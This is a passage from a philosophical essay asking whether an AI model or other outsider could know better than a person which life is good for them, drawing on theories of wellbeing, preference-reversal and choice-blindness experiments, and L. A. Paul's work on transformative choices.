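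Marek feels his own pleasure, which makes him a very good judge of a single hour but a much less good judge of a decade. Daniel Haybron points out in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness that people judging how happy they are have to rely partly on memory, which can mislead them. Some philosophers think people can also be wrong about their present moods, such as anxiety. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* draws a comparison with reading, where people's minds often wander for a while before they notice, although the wandering thoughts are conscious all along. In the same way, Marek might be tense through an afternoon of lessons and realise it only when the last child leaves. Someone who got his curt text messages that afternoon might have realised sooner.

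Haybron, who isn't a hedonist, thinks happiness is a person's emotional condition, which includes being prone to certain moods. He thinks the pleasure of eating a cracker has nothing to do with it. On this view people have even more room for error. A review of *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of Tom, who is on holiday with an old friend after a divorce. Tom feels cheerful most of the time, but twice he bursts into tears for no apparent reason. If being easily distressed counts against happiness, Tom is less happy than he feels, and his friend may notice this before he does.

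Other philosophers have more confidence in people's own reports. Skidelsky's *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* argues that people are fallible about their own happiness but probably reliable in general. It adds that nobody can call them reliable without already having some other measure of how happy they are. Anyone who says that an AI is more reliable than Marek also needs some other measure of Marek's happiness.

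Overstating his happiness could distort Marek's decision only if he did it more for one life than for the other. Haybron suggests that many people report being satisfied with their lives because they think they ought to be grateful. Marek may feel he has no right to complain about playing the piano for a living, but feel free to complain about working in an office.

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. In it, a machine could give Marek the experience of playing to full concert halls for the rest of his life, and he would never know he was attached to it. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. If the machine would be bad for him, then even a perfect record of his feelings would leave out part of what is good for him.

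### Getting what he wants

On the simplest desire theory, something is good for Marek if he wants it. He wants to play for real audiences, and the machine wouldn't give him any. Desire theories are popular in large part because economists found it easier to observe people's choices than to measure their pleasure.

On this theory, Marek can hardly be wrong about his ends. If he most wants to record an album of his own music, an assistant that tells him to want a pension instead has misunderstood what would make the pension good for him. But the assistant could still know more than he does about how to get what he wants. Suppose he is refusing the job because he thinks he would have no time to compose. His calendar shows that he composed for 40 hours last year, but for 150 hours during the eight months he once worked as an office temp, because he no longer spent his afternoons teaching. Taking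 the job may then give him a better chance of recording the album.

Other people may also know better than Marek whether he is getting what he wants. Most desires concern the world and not just a feeling, so they can go unfulfilled without the person noticing. If Marek wants other pianists to respect his playing, they are the ones who know whether they do.

Desire theory needs some way of ranking desires, however. The encyclopedia describes a boy who, enraged that his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Counting desires over a whole life deals with this case, but simply adding them up creates another problem, raised by Derek Parfit. Imagine a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which another dose always satisfies. An addict would have thousands of fulfilled desires and no obvious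 benefit. Desire theorists can answer by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole.

That answer gives Marek's wish to be a musician more weight than dozens of small weekly wants, like a warmer flat and an earlier night. A system that learns from his purchases will detect the small wants far more often. Marek has an advantage because he can state the large one, though the system might learn from ten years of messages whether that wish is steady or only returns after good concerts.

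People can occasionally be wrong about their ends too. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing they are incompatible. The philosopher Donald Hubin would treat her later disappointment as a sign that she wanted the marriage only for something she expected it to bring. On Hubin's view, Marek may have wanted company and applause all along, with the piano as a way to get them.

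A harder case is the orphan monk, who has trained in a monastery since early childhood. He can stay, or he can work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those lives are like, and he chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, but he might well have been better off as a gardener.

### What he would want if he knew more

The monk's case leads many philosophers to informed preferences. The first versions of the theory identified a person's good with whatever they would want for themselves if they had full information. This definition has counterexamples. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 on the forum LessWrong, describes someone going to the cinema who would benefit from looking up the showing times. A fully informed version of that person would already know the times and have no wish to look them up. In *Full Information, Well-Being,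 and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a labourer whose fully informed self has learned advanced mathematics and longs to prove theorems, a desire that has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed treating the informed person as an adviser to their actual self. On his account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they considered that self's situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no mistakes in reasoning. The ideal Marek knows how every year of both lives would go. He considers the actual Marek's debts, temper and present standard of playing, and forms a wish about which job the actual Marek should want, rather than choosing one for himself.

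David Enoch has asked why anyone who bases the good on desires should prefer these improved desires. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, improving Marek's desires seems to assume that they should match some good that exists independently of them.

Sobel replies that the improvements concern the options, not some prior truth about what is good. The organisers of a careful ice-cream tasting cleanse people's palates between flavours and vary the order, which ensures that each person's preference is for the ice cream as it really is. They can see why this helps without knowing which flavour anyone likes best. Similarly, if Marek has a false picture of the office when he rejects it, his preference isn't about the actual office.

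An AI could help a lot by organising such a tasting. It could remind Marek of last winter's unpaid invoices, arrange a few days for him at the insurance company, and avoid asking him the morning after a triumphant concert. Marek would still do the tasting himself, and he could change his mind without the AI having known the answer beforehand.

### Could an AI stand in for the adviser?

A more ambitious role for the AI is to stand in for the ideal adviser. On Railton's theory, only the informed Marek's wishes count, so the AI's own opinion about the job has no authority. But the AI could try to predict those wishes.

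Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains, an AI would do roughly what most people would agree in wanting if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky sketches how this might work for one person:

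1. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions.
2. It separates what the person values from what the person believes.
3. It replaces the person's beliefs with its own, more accurate ones.
4. It runs the model again to see what the person would then choose.

If someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. If the model is told to assume they know it is bleach, it predicts that they will choose water instead.

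The second step is much harder with Marek. Suppose he dismisses every office job, saying that musicians with day jobs are finished. He may believe that they stop improving. Evidence could show that he is wrong, and correcting that belief in the model might reverse the refusal. Or he may value a life devoted only to music, and then correcting his beliefs should not change the refusal. He would turn down the same jobs either way, and he might not know which reason is his. Yudkowsky accepts that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and that getting coherent advice from it is far from trivial.

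Shemmer raises a different problem: the adviser has to wish the person well. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows what suits John rather than what is good for the neighbour. An informed Marek could want things for the actual Marek out of contempt or embarrassment. Requiring the informed Marek to be benevolent would make the definition circular, since being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone.

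Shemmer also argues that the adviser can't reasonably want Marek to want something if nobody could justify it to him, or at least to someone he had good reason to trust. What the adviser may recommend therefore depends on what it could reliably convey. This would disqualify a system that had found a pattern in a million careers but couldn't explain what the pattern had to do with Marek. Shemmer sees this as an objection to Railton's theory, because we ordinarily think that something can be good for people even if nobody could have convinced them of it. That seems right. Without an explanation, Marek would have less reason to trust the system, but the office could still be the better life for him.

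### Can one person compare all those lives?

Twenty-five years of touring might give Marek such an exacting ear that playing with amateurs at weekends would be painful. If he spent those years in an office instead, he might love playing with them and find the thought of touring lonely. The ideal adviser has to know what it is like to live each life and compare the two from a single point of view. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati separately argued that no such point of view exists.

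Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable. For example, an adviser who had to know what each of someone's possible first kisses would be like couldn't try them one after another, because only one could be the first. A more promising arrangement is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life while also remembering hundreds of others may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

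Sobel had two further objections. The first is that people's outlooks change, so the ideal adviser of Marek at 34 might disagree with the ideal adviser of Marek at 54, and the theory doesn't settle which to follow. The second is that the adviser might be so used to its own perfection that it saw Marek's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and concluded that he would be better off dead.

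Rosati's argument concerns the adviser's character. Norlin (1995) explains in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of resolute obtuseness does, because each life cultivates some sensibilities and suppresses others. To appreciate either life fully, a person must already be a certain sort of person. Anyone who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

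Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove that the adviser is impossible, and that her arguments affect only theories that require knowing everything. A theory could instead refer to what Marek would want if he knew everything he is capable of knowing. This looks sensible for someone choosing between two jobs, but Marek may be unable to imagine how anyone could be content in an insurance office. This theory might then rank the office lower because of a gap in his imagination, as the simple desire theory did with the monk.

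A computer avoids some of these difficulties. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of replies to Sobel, argues that Sobel imagines the adviser as far too human. A machine could store a description of every life without forgetting any of them or going mad. But this may not answer Rosati. The theory requires Marek's preference between the two lives, and a system that takes in both descriptions without having his personality doesn't have that preference. It has to model Marek as he would be after absorbing both lives, and somebody has to decide which possible version of him to model.

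Muehlhauser and crazy88 have a better reply in defense of AI. A definition of the good has to give the right answer in every case, but a method for finding out what is good can be useful even if it is only roughly accurate. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, who have developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament, so that no single version has to have lived every life.

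The result would depend on who sits in the parliament. Suppose it contains six touring Mareks and four office Mareks, and each votes for the life he has led. Music wins six to four, but would lose by the same margin if the numbers were reversed. Giving more votes to those who care more would help only if there were a way to compare the strength of a touring Marek's feelings with an office Marek's. The two essayists acknowledge that members could misjudge lives they haven't led, and that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, mad members could decide the vote in a randomly selected parliament.

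A rough method also has to be estimating something. If no ideal adviser could exist, Marek's good can't be whatever that adviser would want, so the parliament must be estimating something else. The reply therefore defends the AI's method only if some other theory of wellbeing is true.

Some pairs of lives may also be impossible to rank. A reader of Gwern's survey suggests that this may be so if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend the other. Marek would then make no mistake by staying a pianist, and the assistant would be wrong to tell him that the office was better.

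In 2009 Sobel still thought these objections were serious, but he believed informed-desire theories remained the most plausible available.

### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

The encyclopedia describes a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that a life spent counting grass is the best one for her. Those who think she is missing something often prefer an objective-list theory, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. The psychologist Martin Seligman has a similar list: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

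People work out what belongs on the list through argument and reflection, and Marek has no special authority on it. His grandmother or a philosopher could know as well as he does that friendship is good for people, and so could a language model trained on centuries of writing on the subject. But the list alone isn't enough to settle his choice. Suppose we score his two lives out of ten for four goods.

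| | Achievement | Friendship | Health | Enjoyment | Total | Total if achievement counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 31 |
| Office worker | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 28 |

The office is slightly better if the goods count equally, but the piano is better if achievement counts double. T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who doubts that wellbeing is a useful idea in ethics, thinks no theory is ever likely to tell us how to make such comparisons, because they depend so much on context. The encyclopedia responds that people do make them, for instance when a well-paid job would take them far from their family and friends. That is true, but people who can make these comparisons in their own case may still be unable to give an outsider a formula for doing so.

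Outsiders can often work out the scores. A doctor may know more about how late nights affect Marek's health, and other pianists can probably judge better than he can whether his playing is a real achievement, since people tend to misjudge their own abilities when they badly want to have them. But Marek knows more about how close he is to the rest of the band.

The weights are a bigger problem. If they are the same for everyone, an outsider can learn them the same way as the list. If they vary from person to person, the obvious evidence of Marek's is what he prefers. But an objective-list theory gives us reason to distrust that evidence, because he may be one of the many people who care too little about their health. Anyone who claims to know his weights better than he does has to explain what the claim is based on, if not his preferences or the average person's.

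Perfectionism is a version of this approach in which things belong on the list because they develop human nature, for example the capacity to reason. A piano teacher might know better than Marek how far he could still develop, and might see the office as a waste. Haybron objects with the case of Angela, a diplomat about to begin a retirement she has earned and looks forward to. She accepts one more important assignment because nobody else is as well qualified. She exercises more skill and virtue than she would have in retirement, but seems worse off.

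Haybron argues that wellbeing consists largely in fulfilling one's individual nature, especially one's emotional nature. He describes Henry, who knows he would be happier running a model-railway shop but prefers to be a farmer because he considers farming nobler. Henry has the relevant facts and isn't confused about what he wants. Haybron still thinks Henry is wrong about his own good, because he sets too little value on his happiness.

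Marek could be in the same position. Suppose he agrees that the office would make him calmer and happier, but thinks a musician's life is worth more. On an informed-preference theory, that could make the piano better for him. On Haybron's theory, he may be making Henry's mistake, and someone who has followed his moods for years could be better able to see it. The assistant can't find out which theory is correct by collecting more data about Marek.

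### Happiness that is really his own

L. W. Sumner's theory gives the person a larger role. It identifies wellbeing with authentic happiness, which means being happy with one's life in a way that is informed and autonomous. On this view, Marek's endorsement of his life is part of what makes it good for him, not just evidence that it is. But endorsement isn't enough by itself. If he sincerely endorsed the musician's life but it left him despondent, he wouldn't be happy, so he wouldn't be doing well by Sumner's standard either.

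Suppose Marek is happy as a pianist, but his sister has been secretly paying the club to book him. An AI assistant discovers this in her messages, so it knows something Marek doesn't that could undermine his wellbeing. On Sumner's view, how much the information matters depends on Marek's own priorities, and only he can make that judgment. He might be crushed, or he might not mind, and the assistant may be able to predict which.

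The autonomy requirement is meant to deal with adaptive preferences, such as those of people who are content only because they have absorbed their oppressors' values. It also raises the question of whether Marek's opinion of office work is his own, since his first teacher told him from the age of six that it was for failures. An outsider who knows this history may notice the teacher's influence in what Marek takes to be his own opinion. The same requirement limits what an AI could achieve by persuasion. If the assistant manipulated Marek into loving the office, his happiness there wouldn't count as authentic.

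Critics doubt that Sumner's conditions succeed. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a deceived person's happiness is still that person's own response to life, and that some people may prefer to stay ignorant. If Marek would rather not know who pays for his concerts, it is hard to say why the information should count against him. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that these conditions lead Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism. An outsider has less room to correct a person's judgment the more these conditions depend on that person's own attitudes.

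### Does it have to appeal to him?

Many philosophers accept a requirement called resonance, that nothing can be good for a person if it could never appeal to them. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses this as the idea that the goals by which we judge someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own. If Marek would never care about a pension, however much he learned or experienced, it would be odd to insist that having one was good for him in itself.

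How strict the requirement is depends on whose response counts. According to the encyclopedia, a desire theory should count only desires a person actually has, so fulfilling a desire that Marek would have if he knew more doesn't benefit him now. On that view, the assistant could know at most that the office would become good for him once he wanted it. Sobel is more permissive. He thinks butter pecan ice cream already suits someone who has never tried it but would love it. People who ask locals to recommend a restaurant don't find the advice alien just because they don't yet want to eat there.

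Rosati's condition falls between these two. What is good for Marek must connect with what he would care about in ordinary good conditions, free of distress and aware of the available information. She doubts the ideal adviser can meet this condition, because the adviser may have acquired concerns the actual person lacks. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want her to. Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information theories against a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals about what sort of person to be among their present motivations. If Marek already wishes he were more patient and less restless, a calmer Marek's wishes aren't so foreign to him.

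Resonance limits what an outsider could know, because it rules out goods that are unrelated to how Marek could respond to them. But other people can sometimes tell what will appeal to someone before that person can. When Marek was six, he wanted to play football, but an aunt who had watched him pick out tunes on her piano paid for piano lessons instead. She knew something about what would be good for him that he didn't. To make a similar claim about the office, the assistant would have to show how it could come to appeal to Marek as he is now, not just that a very different Marek would like it.

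Some defenders of objective lists reject resonance and accept that things can be good for people who could never care about them. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which friendship or achievement benefits people only if they enjoy or want it. Under a hybrid theory, an outsider who knew all about the goods on the list would still have to find out whether Marek would enjoy or want them.

| Theory | What someone must know | Who is better placed | What would count as an error by Marek |
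|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant each life would be, added up over the years | Marek for the present moment; possibly an outsider with good records for the past, and with good forecasts for the future | Remembering the concerts and forgetting the invoices |
| Actual desire | What he wants, how much, and what would achieve it | Marek on ends; often an outsider on means | Refusing the job to protect composing time that it would actually increase |
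| Informed preference | What a fully informed Marek would want the actual Marek to want | Either, if the question has an answer | Rejecting an office life that he has imagined wrongly |
| Objective list | Which things are good, how much of each he would have, and how to weigh them | An outsider may know the list and some of the scores; it is unclear who knows the weights | Thinking that friendship or health is of no value to him |
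| Perfectionism | Which life would better develop his human capacities | Often a teacher or other expert | Underestimating how far he could develop |
| Haybron's self-fulfilment | Which life fits his emotional nature | Possibly someone who has observed him for years | Giving up happiness for a life he considers nobler |
| Sumner's authentic happiness | Whether he would be happy, and whether his endorsement would be informed and autonomous | Marek on what matters to him; sometimes an outsider on facts and influences he has missed | Endorsing a life that he would reject, by his own priorities, if he knew the facts |

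## Is there a fact to know before the person has decided or lived it?

Anyone who claims to know better than Marek which of two lives would be better for him assumes that one of them would be, and that could be false. His preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. Some choices change people so much that it is unclear whether anyone can judge those choices beforehand. And two lives can be so different that neither is better than the other.

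### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If they preferred the safe bet, they should have asked more for it. But 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Most had described their preferences as fairly strong, so they weren't just indifferent.

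The stakes were imaginary, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment for real money. The 14 participants chose between the bets and priced each one three times, and the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. When participants chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. One student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points, but asked for 500 to 650 points for the long shot. In an interview published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, he said he was satisfied with his answers.

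The researchers suggest that someone setting a price starts from the prize and adjusts downward, so the prize strongly influences the price. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. A system could learn this and predict both of the student's answers correctly, but there may be no further fact about which bet he really prefers.

Something similar could happen with Ruth's two jobs. If a friend asks which she would rather have, she may think first about the patients. If a recruiter asks what salary she would need for each, she may think first about money. Her two answers may therefore conflict.

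### A price from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might decide whether they bought one of the products. The digits should have made no difference, but students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

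Because people may not have known what a keyboard was worth, the researchers also had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds and then say how much money they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Ignorance of the experience can't explain the difference, since everyone knew what the noise was like.

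People's later prices were orderly, even though the starting point was arbitrary. For example, they wanted more money to listen to a longer noise. Ariely and colleagues think a first decision can set a value that later decisions follow, which makes it look as if the person had a stable preference all along.

This is a problem for a system that learns from someone's past behaviour. Suppose a manager once happened to offer Ruth £200 to work on a public holiday, and she has asked for about £200 ever since. An AI assistant with ten years of her records could predict her price accurately without having discovered how much her holidays are worth to her.

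### Defending a choice they never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for their reasons. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

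People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of the 354 switched trials. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some people who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

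The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found that people noticed no more than a third of switches between jams or between teas. Even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half.

These people may have had a weak preference and quickly forgotten it, or trusted the experimenter more than their own memory, so the result doesn't show that they had no preference to begin with. There was certainly a fact about which face each person had chosen, and the experimenter knew it better than they did. Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence that there was no preference to know than that an outsider can know someone's past choices better than they do.

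### What these experiments leave untouched

Someone can put arbitrary prices on a cordless keyboard, which few people care much about, and still have stable core values. Even in the experiment with the digits, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, though this isn't strong evidence of stable values because almost anyone would rank the two that way. The study in which people chose between whole lives is more relevant. Four weeks later, they repeated about three-quarters of their choices, compared with the half expected from guessing.

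Stable values can still leave a close decision open. Ruth may have been sure for 20 years that she cares about patients and about her family without ever settling how many evenings at home she would give up to run a ward. If her answer depends on whether someone has just mentioned the rota or the salary, she may be deciding how to weigh work against family as she answers.

How much this matters depends on the theory of wellbeing. If Ruth's good consists in getting what she wants, it may be unsettled when her preferences are. If it consists in how her life feels, a preference she formed this morning doesn't change how tired she would be on the ward at midnight.

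### Deciding whether to have a child

Some experiences raise a different doubt. Suppose Ruth has no children and is deciding whether to have one. Most people would tell her to imagine what it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't rationally decide that way. The argument in Paul (2015), *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, goes roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, Ruth has to estimate how good each outcome would be for her, at least approximately.
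2. If she is deciding by what her life would be like, the value of having a child depends largely on what it would be like for her to have that child.
3. She can't know what that is like until she has one.
4. She therefore can't estimate its value, even approximately.
5. So she can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and she can't rationally choose to remain childless on this basis either.

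For the third step, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul thinks a childless person similarly can't know what having a child is like, and that looking after other people's children doesn't help enough. Paul isn't against having children, and allows that people can decide rationally on other grounds.

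Paul also distinguishes between learning something from an experience and becoming a different person through it. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches people what it tastes like, but it rarely changes what they care about. Having a child usually does both. So even if Ruth somehow learned in advance what parenthood was like, she might still wonder whether to judge it by the values she has now or the ones she would have later.

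### Knowing the value without knowing the feeling

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. In their example, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience they have never had. Thousands have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Someone who hasn't been inside therefore has excellent evidence that it would be good for them. Similarly, people who have never spent a year in solitary confinement can tell that they would hate it.

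Parents disagree more than the funfair's visitors, however. In an example from Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. Suppose that remaining childless would be worth 0 to Ruth. If she knows nothing else, the expected value of having a child is:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8

On these figures Ruth should remain childless, although 70% of parents are glad to have children. But suppose the assistant finds good evidence in her history that her own chances are 15%, 70% and 15%. The expected value rises to 1.8, which reverses the recommendation. An outsider who could tell which parents she resembled would know something important about her interests.

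Paul finds it bizarre that a woman who has always expected a child to make her happy might remain childless because of statistics about other people. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because other people's experiences are evidence of how satisfied she would be. They seem right about what she could know, provided the statistics include people like her.

Pettigrew discusses an objection from the philosopher Sarah Moss, who thinks that probabilities drawn from statistics often don't count as knowledge. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year. Someone who on that basis gives a 35-year-old man a 0.7% chance of dying doesn't know that this is his risk, because they haven't ruled out that the rate is different for men of 35. By the same reasoning, an assistant that gives Ruth a 70% chance of being a happy parent, based only on the overall figure, doesn't know that this is her chance,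 though its forecast could still be better than hers.

### An adviser that has lived no human life

People can judge the value of an experience they haven't shared. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog bounding along a beach, wagging his tail and chasing a seagull. Nobody watching knows what it is like to be a dog, but anyone can see that he is having a good time. Similarly, a language model might be able to judge the value of parenthood even though it has never held a baby or gone a week without sleep, and so seems to be in a much worse position than Ruth, who has at least lived a human life, though not a parent's.

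Paul makes a concession that better supports the case for the AI. Paul says that if a perfect duplicate of Ruth had a child and described the experience to her, Ruth probably still wouldn't know what it is like. But Paul accepts that the duplicate could tell Ruth how to value the experience, and that Ruth could then use this to decide rationally. Paul dismisses the case as science fiction, but it still shows that words, which an AI can also use, could convey the value of an experience to Ruth even when they couldn't convey what it is like.

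A digital twin wouldn't be a duplicate of this kind, because it hasn't had a child either. The closest real substitute is testimony from parents who were a lot like Ruth before they had children, and an AI could collect far more of it than she could. The women who used a stranger's rating to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date also did well without having met the man.

In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin argues that what an experience is like depends on other facts about the experience and on facts about the person having it, and that people can learn these facts beforehand. If so, detailed records of both would bring an outsider closer to knowing how parenthood would go for Ruth.

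Ruth does have an advantage in understanding what parents mean. When one tells her he has never been so tired, she can compare it with her worst run of night shifts. The AI has to work out how bad that is from other evidence, such as how much people will pay for a night's sleep. Parents may also feel that they ought to say they are glad, and the AI is more easily misled by such testimony because it has no similar experience to check it against.

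A system without human experience seems less able to understand what parenthood is like, but it may be no worse at predicting whether parenthood would be good for Ruth. She has never been a parent, so she also has to rely on other people's evidence for much of her answer.

### When the person's values change

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Ruth would love being a parent. She treasures her free evenings, but after a year with a child she would hardly miss them. Knowing this doesn't settle whether to weigh the loss of those evenings by her current feelings or her later ones.

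Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves value each outcome. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for her own decisions. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and then the job would suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

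Suppose, to keep things simple, that her past values don't count, and that she rates the two jobs out of ten.

| | Her rating now | Her rating once in the job | Average, if both count equally | Average, if her present rating counts for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Police officer | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Police work scores higher only if Aneri's present values get less than a fifth of the weight. An assistant could predict every rating perfectly and still not know which job was better for her, because the ratings don't determine how much each self should count. It would also have to assume that a 7 from one self means the same as a 7 from the other.

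Waiting to see what a person thinks afterwards doesn't always settle which choice was better for her. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. Whichever she does, an outsider who advised the opposite could later claim that she had come to agree with them.

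In a paper about nudges, which are gentle ways of steering people's choices, Pettigrew discusses a worry raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Someone nudged into a life-changing decision may approve of it afterwards only because it changed their values. If Ruth's assistant talked her into having a child, her later gratitude wouldn't be enough to show that it had known her interests better than she did.

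### Neither better nor exactly equal

Even if Marek's values never changed, he might find that neither of his two lives was better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. The main support for this is the small-improvement argument.

Suppose Marek has thought hard about both lives and judges that neither is better. The insurance company then offers him another £100 a year. The office job is now better than it was, but he still doesn't think it is better than being a pianist. If the two lives had been exactly equal, even this small improvement would have made the office job the better choice. So if he is right both times, the lives can't have been equal.

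Marek's scores for achievement, friendship, health and enjoyment show how this could happen. Suppose it is reasonable either to count all four equally or to count achievement double. Suppose also that the company improves the office job in a way that raises his health score by one point.

| | All goods count equally | Achievement counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Pianist | 23 | 31 |
| Office worker | 24 | 28 |
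| Office worker, with better health | 25 | 29 |

The improved office job is better than the original under both weightings. But like the original, it is better than the pianist's life only when the goods count equally. Some philosophers would say it is therefore indeterminate which life is better, while Chang would say the lives are on a par. Either way, an assistant that used only one set of weights would confidently call one life better, and it would be wrong to, even if all its scores were accurate.

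Dougherty and colleagues describe a similar problem with parenthood. Someone might be equally sure of a happy life with children and a happy life without them, but there may be no common scale for comparing the joy of watching a child grow with the freedom to pursue their own projects. Standard decision theory can't represent this case because it assumes that people always either prefer one option or are indifferent between the two.

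A simpler explanation for Marek's hesitation is that he doesn't know enough. If he can't tell which of two distant hills is higher, putting a small stone on top of one won't help him decide, even though one could still be higher. Similarly, £100 may be too little to outweigh his uncertainty about what an office would be like.

The argument is more convincing when there is little left to find out. Suppose Marek has played two songs hundreds of times and thinks neither is better. He then improves one slightly by changing a chord, but he still doesn't think it is better than the other. It is hard to see what information he could be missing. He knows much less about the insurance office, so his hesitation about the job is weaker evidence that the two lives are on a par.

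### What an outsider could still know

If Marek is merely ignorant, one life is better for him and he doesn't know which. The assistant might then know better in the ordinary sense, because it has more accurate information about the office or draws a better conclusion from what they both know.

If the lives are on a par, or it is indeterminate which is better, the assistant can't know better than Marek by ranking them. It could still know that neither is better, which Marek may not realise if he has spent months looking for a decisive reason. It could also know that both are better than a third option, such as playing on a cruise ship for nine months of the year. To show that it wasn't just imposing its own ranking, it could check whether the result held under every reasonable set of weights.

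Which life is better for Marek may sometimes depend on a decision he hasn't made. This is close to Moran's point that deciding differs from discovering. Whichever life he committed himself to might become the better one for him. The assistant could then know what would follow from each decision. For example, his history might show that he throws himself into anything musical but has never stuck with an office job for more than eight months. That would be a reason to think he could make the pianist's life good for him by choosing it, but not the office worker's.

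An assistant can also create the preference it claims to have found. Suppose it first asks Ruth whether she would take the clinic job for £45,000, and she then says she would need about £44,000. If it had started with £35,000, she might have said £36,000. In both cases it could predict her next answer very accurately, because its own question had influenced the figure she gave.

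## When can an outsider say that someone's own preferences are mistaken?

Suppose the hospital withdraws its offer before Ruth has decided. Two days later, she tells her sister that she would have hated running a ward and never really wanted to. Her assistant has six weeks of her excited messages about the job, so it might reasonably suspect that she has stopped wanting the job only because she can't have it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The idea gives an outsider a reason to distrust what a person says she wants, but outsiders who use it have often been wrong.

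### The fox and the grapes

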